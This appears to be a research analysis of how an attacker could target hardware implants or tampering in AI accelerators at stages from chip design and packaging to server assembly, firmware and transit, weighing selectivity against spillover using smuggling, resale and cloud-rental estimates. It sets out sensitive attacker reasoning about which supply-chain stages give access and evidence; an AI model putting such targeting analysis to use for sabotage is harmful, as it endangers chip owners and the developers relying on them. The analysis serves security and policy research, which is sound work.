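The last row is inferred from the specifications. HotHardware, citing other reports, quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the export limit, which suggests that the lock is permanent. The A800 can have the same memory as the A100, so the factory could in principle choose between the two after packaging. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory in five stacks of 16 gigabytes each. The original H20 has 96 gigabytes, so it needs six stacks of that size. Nvidia must therefore decide which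 dies will become H20s by the time TSMC attaches the memory, about eight weeks before shipment, and may decide earlier.

An implant in the GH100 die would spread far beyond China. Analysts put H20 shipments at about 1 million in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates about another 350,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Huang has said Nvidia sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China up to October 2025. On those figures, about 75 per cent of the implanted chips would be spillover for an attacker targeting only H20s. Measured by computing power, the spillover would be about 95 per cent, because IFP rates the H200 at almost six times as powerful as the H20. To keep the implant out of other chips, the attacker would have to act at packaging or later, or control which dies went into H20s.

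### Can a labelled chip go somewhere else?

Nvidia thought the H20's label was permanent. It said on an earnings call, transcribed by VectorShift, that the H20 had no market outside China. Huang called the stranded chips "inventory we cannot sell or repurpose", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Takes $4.5B Inventory Charge Due to Chip Trade Policy*. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in its first-quarter results for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). Matthew Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told Fortune (2025) that buyers outside China would choose something better, and that selling H20s at a deep discount could reduce sales of Nvidia's better products.

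A quarter later, Nvidia (2025) reported about $650 million of H20 sales to a customer outside China in its second-quarter results. At Epoch AI's average price of around $11,400 for that year, that is about 57,000 chips. Nvidia also released a $180 million reserve because of the sale. If that was the chips' written-down manufacturing cost, which Epoch AI's figures put at roughly $2,900 each, the sale covered about 62,000 chips. So roughly 60,000 chips made for China, a little under a tenth of the stranded stock, were sold elsewhere.

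If an implant had been active in every H20, about 4 per cent of the affected chips sold by then would have been in the wrong market, before counting any resale. Choosing targets by product would therefore have been a fairly accurate way to target a country, but not a particular company within it. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used the H800, so an implant in that product would not have distinguished between them.

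Parts meant for one market can also be redirected to another before they become finished chips. Fortune reported that Nvidia salvaged about $1 billion of its H20 inventory by reusing "certain materials". Nvidia's description is too vague to tell whether these included unpackaged dies. If they did, an implant an attacker had put into dies meant for China could have ended up in H100s or H200s in America.

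AMD's MI308X was also caught by the export restrictions, but its label still indicated where some of the chips would eventually go. AMD wrote down $800 million of stock in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed $360 million of that in the fourth, once export licences let it sell some of the chips. An attacker who relied on the label might still have reached part of the target, several months late.

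The larger problem is that product labels specific to China don't last. The A800 and H800 were on sale for about a year each and the H20 for 14 months. The American government then moved towards allowing H200 exports, and an H200 for China is the same product that American companies buy. In August 2026 Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the following quarter. A planned Blackwell chip for China, the B30A, would have used one die where the B300 uses two, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China*. Chips for China would then probably have been separated at packaging again, but President Trump refused to allow exports of the B30A.

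### Crypto AG and machines made to order

Selling different versions of a product to different countries can work for decades, as it did for the Swiss company Crypto AG, which sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. According to internal agency histories that the journalists obtained, Crypto AG made secure models for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the Swiss intelligence service had known about the foreign involvement since 1993.

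Targeting was simple because each customer identified itself when ordering, but deciding who counted as friendly was harder. The Post reported that the BND objected to spying on allied governments, while the CIA wanted the rigged machines to go to nearly everyone. The targets included buyers in Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The owners could have spared those countries but chose not to, so the spying on them is not evidence that the targeting failed.

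The Crypto AG case has two main weaknesses as an analogy for AI chips. First, the intelligence agencies owned the seller, so they controlled both the design and the customer list, whereas an infiltrator at a foundry controls neither. Second, Crypto AG sold modest numbers of specialised cipher machines to governments, which had little reason to resell them, whereas GPUs are general-purpose and have many willing buyers. The closest equivalent would be a chip designer that cooperated with its own government and knew which orders were for export.

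### Tampering inside the package

At the packaging stage, the attacker knows the product, and for an H20 also the intended country, but an ordinary H100 or B300 still has many possible owners. The packager places the dies and memory on an interposer, a slab of fine wiring that connects them, so an attacker could tamper with the interposer or a memory stack without touching the main die. A doctored batch of parts might end up in thousands of accelerators before somebody notices.

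The memory supplier is further from the final buyer than the packager is, and may know that a stack is for Nvidia without knowing who will own the finished GPU. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia bought 69 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025. Nvidia also accounted for 58.5 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Tampering with random parts at either stage would therefore mostly affect Nvidia's customers, but it would be a poor way to target a particular company.

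A package may also be harder to check than a chip designed entirely by one company. Shayan, Basu and Karri (2020), in *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration*, studied packages assembled from ready-made dies, or chiplets. The company that combines the chiplets treats them as black boxes and skips the design stages where it would normally add protections against trojans. Shayan and colleagues proposed including functionally diverse chiplets to detect and stop trojans. They tested this with small components, including a processor and an encryption core, on a reprogrammable chip. Adding diverse chiplets to a large accelerator would be much more expensive.

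Tampering during packaging is still easier to find than altered transistors, because packaging features are much larger and any extra component needs space. X-rays can show some of the wiring without destroying the chip, though finding an alteration inside a memory die would require destructive inspection, as with any other die. Epoch AI estimates that the mature form of CoWoS packaging succeeds in 95 to 99 per cent of cases, so tampering that damaged even a tenth of the packages would stand out.

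### Server assembly and the pagers in Lebanon

Server makers often build to a customer's order. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's own H100 servers brought in only about 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the rest. An insider at a server maker may see the buyer's name months after the foundry has lost any influence over the chips.

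A typical H100 server holds eight accelerators, and Nvidia's larger Blackwell systems hold 72. To reach 60,000 accelerators, the attacker would have to tamper with 7,500 of the smaller machines or 834 of the larger ones. A part added to the server's circuit board might give the attacker access, but it would not count as a trojan in the accelerator because the chip and its package would be unchanged. An engineer with the original board design could find the added part without cutting into a chip.

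In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had put spy chips on Supermicro server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The report is unconfirmed, but it shows why people worry about server assembly.

The best confirmed example of a supply chain built around one customer is the one that delivered explosive pagers to Hezbollah. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had distributed exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000 or more. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged responsibility that November. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that a firm in Budapest had made them under licence.

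The attackers created a pager and got Hezbollah to buy it, so they did not need to find Hezbollah's units in a shared stock. Former Israeli agents told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that the sellers quoted high prices to put off ordinary customers who asked about the pager. The physical evidence was inside the battery, and Reuters reported that Hezbollah had run pagers through airport scanners without setting off an alarm.

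An attacker could copy this method by setting up a reseller or a small server company, but not by inventing a rival to Nvidia that a major AI developer would trust with a large order. The pager operation also used thousands of simple devices that could each do damage alone. Sabotaging a training cluster may require many machines that are more complex than pagers and still pass performance tests. The attackers had nearly perfect control over delivery, but the exploding pagers still harmed bystanders. A server fault would not injure people in the same way, but it could harm other companies that depend on the server's work.

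### Firmware can reach one machine or all of them

Malicious firmware changes a device's stored software rather than its circuits, so it is not a hardware trojan. But an attacker can introduce it late, sometimes after delivery, and still send the same altered file to every customer. A compromised supplier can also offer the file to only one customer.

A label for choosing targets may already be available. A device list in openSUSE (2024), a version of Linux, lists the A800 and H800 under different IDs from the A100 and H100. Software can therefore tell a Chinese export version from the unrestricted version, even though the two probably share a die. An attacker with access to a supplier's update system might also know details such as which company requested a particular update.

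Altered firmware leaves evidence that is easier to examine than a hardware trojan's, because investigators can compare firmware copies without dissolving a chip. Owners can also often replace bad firmware once they know about it. Checks on the supplier's digital signature should stop an outsider from installing an altered version, so the attacker would probably need someone inside the supplier or a way around those checks. Firmware comes closest to combining precision with scale, but it lacks much of the permanence that makes a hardware trojan attractive.

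### Interception on the way to the buyer

Transit gives the attacker the most direct information about a target, the delivery address. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has targeted network equipment in transit. An internal NSA article from June 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how staff diverted shipments to a secret location, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. Its photographs show people opening a box with Cisco's logo. In one case, equipment for Syria's state telecommunications company connected to the NSA some months after the agency intercepted it.

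The NSA chose which equipment to intercept by who had ordered it, so other customers' units could remain clean. Interception delayed the shipment and left opened packaging and altered equipment. In 2015 a Cisco executive said the company had begun sending some sensitive customers' orders to unrelated addresses. If interceptors cannot connect a box to its buyer, they have to choose boxes at random.

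For accelerators, the main limit is volume. If a workshop could alter 20 eight-GPU servers every day, it would need 375 days to get through the 7,500 servers in the earlier example, and a large customer might notice missing shipments long before then. The workshop also could not change the circuits in finished chips, so it would have to swap in prepared accelerators or add something to the server.

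But an attacker may not need to compromise 60,000 accelerators. One router can carry a whole organisation's traffic, which made a single interception worthwhile for the NSA. Similarly, an implant in one server that handles model weights might be enough to steal them, if it could get the data out. Sabotage by wearing out chips would require implants in a much larger share of the fleet. Transit is therefore a more plausible stage for theft than for crippling a large fleet.

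### Selectivity against scale

When many companies buy the same chip, attackers generally learn more about the buyer as the number of chips they can reach falls. The exceptions are products made for one market and firmware that distinguishes between customers. An attacker can also put an implant into every die and use a product label added later to determine where it activates, but this leaves the attacker's own side as highly exposed as any fleet-wide implant would.

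The ratings below are judgements about shared accelerators. "Selectivity" means choosing which chips contain the implant or, for firmware, who receives the altered file.

| Stage | Selectivity, and what the attacker knows | Scale of one intervention | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Very low: the product, but few of its eventual owners | Every unit, sometimes several products | Altered circuitry in every chip |
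| Masks | Low: needs a separate set and control of the wafers | Every wafer printed with the altered masks | Altered layout and, if there are two versions, clean chips for comparison |
| Wafer processing | Low: the designer's order | Dozens of dies per wafer | Subtle changes in some chips |
| One fab among several | Low: the site, rarely the buyer | That site's output | Differences between sites |
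| Binning and fuses | Medium if the product has one market, otherwise low | Up to hundreds of thousands of chips a quarter, but only with an earlier implant | Fuse settings, plus the earlier implant |
| Packaging | Medium for an export version, otherwise low | A batch of parts, perhaps thousands of chips | Altered or added parts inside the package |
| Server assembly | High: often the customer's name | 8 or 72 accelerators per machine, up to a whole order | Altered or added parts on a board |
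| Firmware | Low to high: product, customer or both | One machine to the entire installed fleet | A file that investigators can compare |
| Transit | Very high: the delivery address | One shipment | Opened packaging, swapped parts and delays |

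## Where chips end up after resale and smuggling

A chip may not stay at its delivery address. Owners resell chips, smugglers take restricted ones into China, and any implant moves with the chip.

Resale and smuggling make implants harder to target. The target may acquire chips that the attacker left clean because they were meant for someone else, which makes coverage lower than planned. Implanted chips meant for the target may also reach other people, which increases spillover. The best evidence for both effects comes from the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, which prosecutors, journalists and researchers have tried to trace.

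### Epoch AI's two models

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and about 3 per cent of the world's.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated their number with two models. The diversion model estimates how many chips leave legitimate supply chains for China, and the resale model estimates how many go on sale there. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip goes through both diversion and resale.

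The diversion model starts from publicly alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of that capacity. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

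The diversion model's result depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of diverted capacity that has come to light. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. If every alleged chip had reached China, a 25 per cent rate would imply a total of about 1.1 million H100e, and an 80 per cent rate about 350,000. With the reductions included, the model gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

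The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. Each dealer might sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI raised the upper limit for the months after the H20 ban in April 2025 because the Financial Times reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. The model also assumes that about 18 per cent of smuggled chips bypass dealers. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100e.

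The closeness of the two medians is weaker support than it seems, because both models draw on news investigations and five cases appear in the evidence for both. The combined range is also narrower than either model's range, because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, and a high draw from one often cancelled a low draw from the other. The narrower range is reasonable only if the two models' errors are unrelated.

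### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), with a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. The paper models two routes into China. In the first, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in other countries and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities directly from server makers, and send some of the chips to China.

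CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers have reason to exaggerate, and several could be advertising the same chips.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated the total up to the end of 2025. It took the CNAS figure for 2024, counted each chip as one H100e, and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from its own simulation. News of the Supermicro indictment had raised the simulation's 2025 estimate by 30 per cent, from 240,000.

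| | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% range for H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | about 140,000 | about 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | about 378,000 | about 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | about 466,000 | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI calculated the H100e figures for CNAS and the chip count for ChinaTalk. Its own estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips were more powerful. It thinks that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The most common of these, the B200, has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

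The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's work. All three agree that smugglers probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips, and that the uncertainty is very large.

### Nvidia's denial and Huang's testimony

Nvidia has disputed that many of its chips are smuggled. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, though it couldn't tell where the chips physically were. *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (Tom's Hardware) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as replying that governments, researchers and the media had all found "insignificant diversion", amounting to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases".

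The spokesperson did not say what the percentage was a share of. If it was a share of all Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the claim may well be true. Nvidia says tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries. Epoch AI attributes about 80,000 chips to the Supermicro case, which would be 0.4 per cent of 20 million. But court cases include only smuggling that prosecutors know about. Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would be about 2.3 per cent of 20 million. Even a small share of Nvidia's sales can make up a large share of China's computing capacity.

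The spokesperson also called smuggled chips "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing capacity China already produces for itself. This claim is much harder to defend. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have supplied the equivalent of about 904,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled capacity is almost three-quarters of that, and even its low estimate is about a third.

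Huang was less dismissive when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", and insisted that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

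Huang's testimony shows that smuggling happens, but not how much. It also matters for targeting, because Nvidia cannot reliably tell who has its chips, and neither could an attacker who stole its sales records.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to send restricted servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* states that the charges are only accusations.

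Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia, which they call Company-1, posed as the final customer. Between 2024 and 2025 it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Many went from American assembly plants to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers took this route in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

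The defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines. Before a visit by the US Department of Commerce, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) also reports the indictment's claims that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and that false leases made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

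Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says the defendants deceived it. Sun's plea makes it very likely that some servers went to China but does not establish how many. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went there.

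### What false records do to a target list

If the prosecutors are right, a server maker's shipping records listed Company-1 as the owner of servers that were really going to China. An attacker who used those records to pick out China's servers for tampering would have missed these. If the attacker had instead tampered with the servers listed as Company-1's, at least half the implants would probably have ended up in China.

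Checking the warehouse would have made things worse, because an inspector would have found that the serial numbers on the dummy servers matched the shipping list, and a false entry would then have looked verified.

Moving a sticker does not change any identity number stored inside the chip, so somebody who could query the real machine might still identify it. But the attacker has to choose which chips to implant before the servers leave, when the smuggler's paperwork may be the only information about the final owner.

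Serial numbers are more useful for tracing a machine's origin afterwards. In November 2026 Bloomberg found the serial number of one of Nvidia's large Blackwell racks in Chinese loan documents, where a company had offered the rack as collateral. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how reporters entered the number into a public warranty database and traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. The rack was in a Shanghai data centre, but Gigabyte later said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), so an attacker who relied on Gigabyte's shipping record would have had the wrong country.

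Customs forms can be wrong too. In May 2025 a company linked to the same data centre received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia that was described as "storage chassis". Each unit cost about $264,000, which is far too much for a storage chassis but within the price range of a server with Hopper chips. CNAS cites reports of smugglers labelling chips as tea or toys.

These errors are probably not spread evenly across Nvidia's customers. None of the alleged diverters on Epoch AI's list is a large American cloud company. Shipping records therefore probably show where chips end up more reliably for Microsoft or Meta than for small cloud companies and resellers in Southeast Asia.

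The records may also improve. Nvidia has introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang says helps to detect smuggling, and CNAS wants chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to send high-end accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. These measures should help the authorities track chips, but a more accurate record of who has which chip would also give anyone who stole it a better target list.

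### Megaspeed's missing chips

The Megaspeed case is less certain than the Supermicro one. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the difference, about 50,000 chips (111,000 H100 equivalents), as possibly diverted, but its model includes the possibility that none went to China.

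At least some of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Huang testified that data centres often keep servers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. But he also said Nvidia came to believe that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Nvidia's top lawyer put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* dates the listing to June 2025, a month after investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.

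In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. The order, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), cites a "significant risk" that the listed companies were "being or becoming involved" in diversion, which is not a finding that Megaspeed diverted anything. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Shanghai data centre has ties to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware there.

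If the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations were both fully true, the two companies' customer records would have placed chips with a capacity of about 252,000 H100e in Southeast Asia when they were really in China. That is more than the capacity of all the H20s Nvidia sold legally in China.

### Second-hand sales

Chips also change hands legally, and any implants go with them, so resale can change coverage and spillover without any action by the attacker. Suppose a target has 20,000 accelerators, 10,000 of them implanted, and no one else has implanted chips. If the target sells 4,000 of the implanted ones and replaces them with clean new models, coverage drops from 50 to 30 per cent and spillover rises from zero to 40 per cent.

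Demand for old accelerators is strong, which makes them worth reselling. Tom's Hardware reports that five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chips have tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000. There seem to be no good public figures for the size of the second-hand market, so nobody can say how quickly a well-targeted implant would spread through it.

Smuggled chips can keep moving after they reach China, where selling them is not illegal. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. So an attacker who correctly predicted that a batch would be smuggled into China might still not know which Chinese company would get it.

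### An implant in H20s compared with one in every Nvidia chip

The comparison below of a narrow and a broad attack on China is arithmetic based on Epoch AI's estimates. If 660,000 H100e is a third of China's capacity, the total is about 2 million H100e. As a rough check, ChinaTalk's estimates for legally imported, smuggled and Chinese-made chips add up to about 1.8 million. Both totals leave out chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely.

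An attacker might put an implant only in H20s. Epoch AI estimates that China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, so the implant would cover about 11 per cent of China's computing capacity. Spillover would be limited to the roughly 4 per cent of H20s that Nvidia sold outside China.

If the attacker instead put an implant in every Nvidia chip, the smuggled ones would also have it. The smuggled chips and the H20s together come to 880,000 H100e, or 44 per cent of China's capacity, assuming all the smuggled chips are Nvidia's. The real share would be higher, because China also bought A100s, A800s and H800s legally. ChinaTalk estimates these at about 217,000 H100e, which would raise the share to about 55 per cent.

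Spillover depends on how much Nvidia capacity exists worldwide. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100e for the leading chip designers. If Nvidia made 60 per cent of that, which is an assumption and not an Epoch AI figure, the implant would be in 12 million H100e, and about 93 per cent of that capacity would be outside China. Including the older legal chips lowers this share to 91 per cent, and it stays above 90 per cent as long as Nvidia's total is more than about 11 million H100e.

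| | Implant only in H20s | Implant in every Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted capacity in China | 220,000 H100e | At least 880,000 H100e |
| Coverage of China's 2 million H100e | 11% | At least 44% |
| Spillover | About 4% | 91 to 93% |

The broad implant reaches at least 44 per cent of China's capacity, which is at least four times as much as the narrow one reaches. Smuggled chips account for 33 of those 44 percentage points. An attacker who relied on product labels would miss all the smuggled chips, but one who ignored labels would reach them without having to know about the smuggling. The broad implant would also affect more than 10 H100e of capacity outside China for every one inside. A Chinese attacker who used it would expose at least 44 per cent of its own side's capacity.

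These percentages vary a lot across Epoch AI's range of smuggling estimates. The next table keeps the rest of China's capacity at 1.34 million H100e and Nvidia's worldwide total at 12 million, and again leaves out the older legal chips.

| Smuggled capacity | Coverage, H20s only | Coverage, every Nvidia chip | Spillover, every Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 13% | 31% | 96% |
| 660,000 H100e | 11% | 44% | 93% |
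| 1.6 million H100e | 7% | 62% | 85% |

A real attack would cover less than this, because one altered design would affect at most one generation of Nvidia's chips, and none already sold. Epoch AI's assumptions about the mix of smuggled chips imply that smuggled Hoppers amount to very roughly 280,000 H100e and smuggled Blackwells to 340,000. An implant in every Hopper die, including those in H20s and H800s, would have covered about 30 per cent of China's capacity, and an implant in every Blackwell about 17 per cent.

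H100e also understates the H20's importance because it doesn't account for memory speed. The H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk argues that it may be better than an H100 at running finished models for users. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, about three times Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips. An implant only in H20s might therefore greatly disrupt the services a Chinese company already runs but do little to stop it from training a new model.

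## Cloud rental and the difference between owner and user

An attacker may know where a chip is and who bought it without knowing whose models run on it. Many AI developers rent accelerators from cloud companies, which buy and install the chips and sell access over a network. A developer's purchase records may therefore list almost none of the chips it depends on, and the cloud company's records list chips used by many unrelated customers.

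This makes coverage ambiguous, because a developer that rents could be measured by the chips it owns or by the chips it uses.

### How much capacity the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running finished models. The table's last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion project.

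| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta, its parent company |
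| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | SpaceX, its parent company |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. An attacker who put implants in every chip OpenAI had bought for itself would barely affect its work. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between their AI labs and other uses.

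The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, by the median estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. If every AI chip in the world carried an implant and the attacker targeted all five developers, others would still be using more than 60 per cent of the implanted capacity.

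Several companies can be involved between a chip's owner and its user. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out again, and that Meta, which owns a huge fleet, also rents from Google and CoreWeave. A chip might belong to a small cloud company, form part of Microsoft's service and run a third company's model.

It can also be unclear who counts as a chip's user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and OpenAI does not control those machines. Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total but thinks they might add around 25 per cent to it, and at most 50. These machines would matter to an attacker who wanted to steal OpenAI's model weights, since they have to hold the weights, but much less to one who wanted to disrupt training.

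Rental also affects the spillover from an implant in a custom chip. An implant in every TPU would have almost no spillover if the target were Google as an owner, but large spillover if the target were Google DeepMind, because Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. That business serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Even if DeepMind used only TPUs, its 1.58 million H100e would be about 40 per cent of Google's TPU capacity, so spillover would be about 60 per cent.

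Outsiders can sometimes tell quite precisely who uses a rented chip. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's capacity, had Trainium2 chips equivalent to around 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If Anthropic used all of them, an implant in those chips would cover about 42 per cent of its capacity, or 29 to 59 per cent across Epoch AI's range. Anthropic's name would not be on the order for the chips, but the news has reported that the campus is for Anthropic.

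### Chinese companies that rent abroad

For years, American rules restricted where Nvidia's best chips could go, but not who could use them remotely. China could not legally import the chips, but a data centre in Malaysia could. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that chips could sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", according to The Straits Times.

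The best-known figure for this trade comes from an S&P Global report, which found that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to the Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The figure covers data-centre capacity in general, so it does not show how many restricted chips those companies use.

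Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, alleged in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had accessed high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. The evidence for Singapore is thinner. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand among the countries that suddenly became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and attributes much of that growth to data centres serving China. But a country recorded as an importer may only be a middleman. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia never entered the country.

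Rented chips would change the earlier coverage figures for China. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies used 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips abroad on top of the 2 million H100e at home. An implant in every Nvidia chip would then cover about 55 per cent of the capacity they used, up from 44 per cent. Coverage by an H20-only implant would fall from 11 to 9 per cent, because an attacker who targeted chips sold to China would miss the rented ones.

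### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Department of Commerce, has now tried to close the gap. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

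BIS sets the threshold low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak speed added up across all the chips involved. That is equivalent to 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's large Blackwell racks, according to National Law Review. A data centre cannot get under the threshold by splitting the work between sites that operate as a single pool, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

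Sellers now have to know who their customers' customers are. Before shipping, a chip or server company should obtain the results of the data centre's own checks on its tenants, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

The rule also applies to chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an owner may need a new licence just because the user changes. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. As recently as May 2026, BIS (2026) guidance told legitimate operators that they did not have to stop using installed chips.

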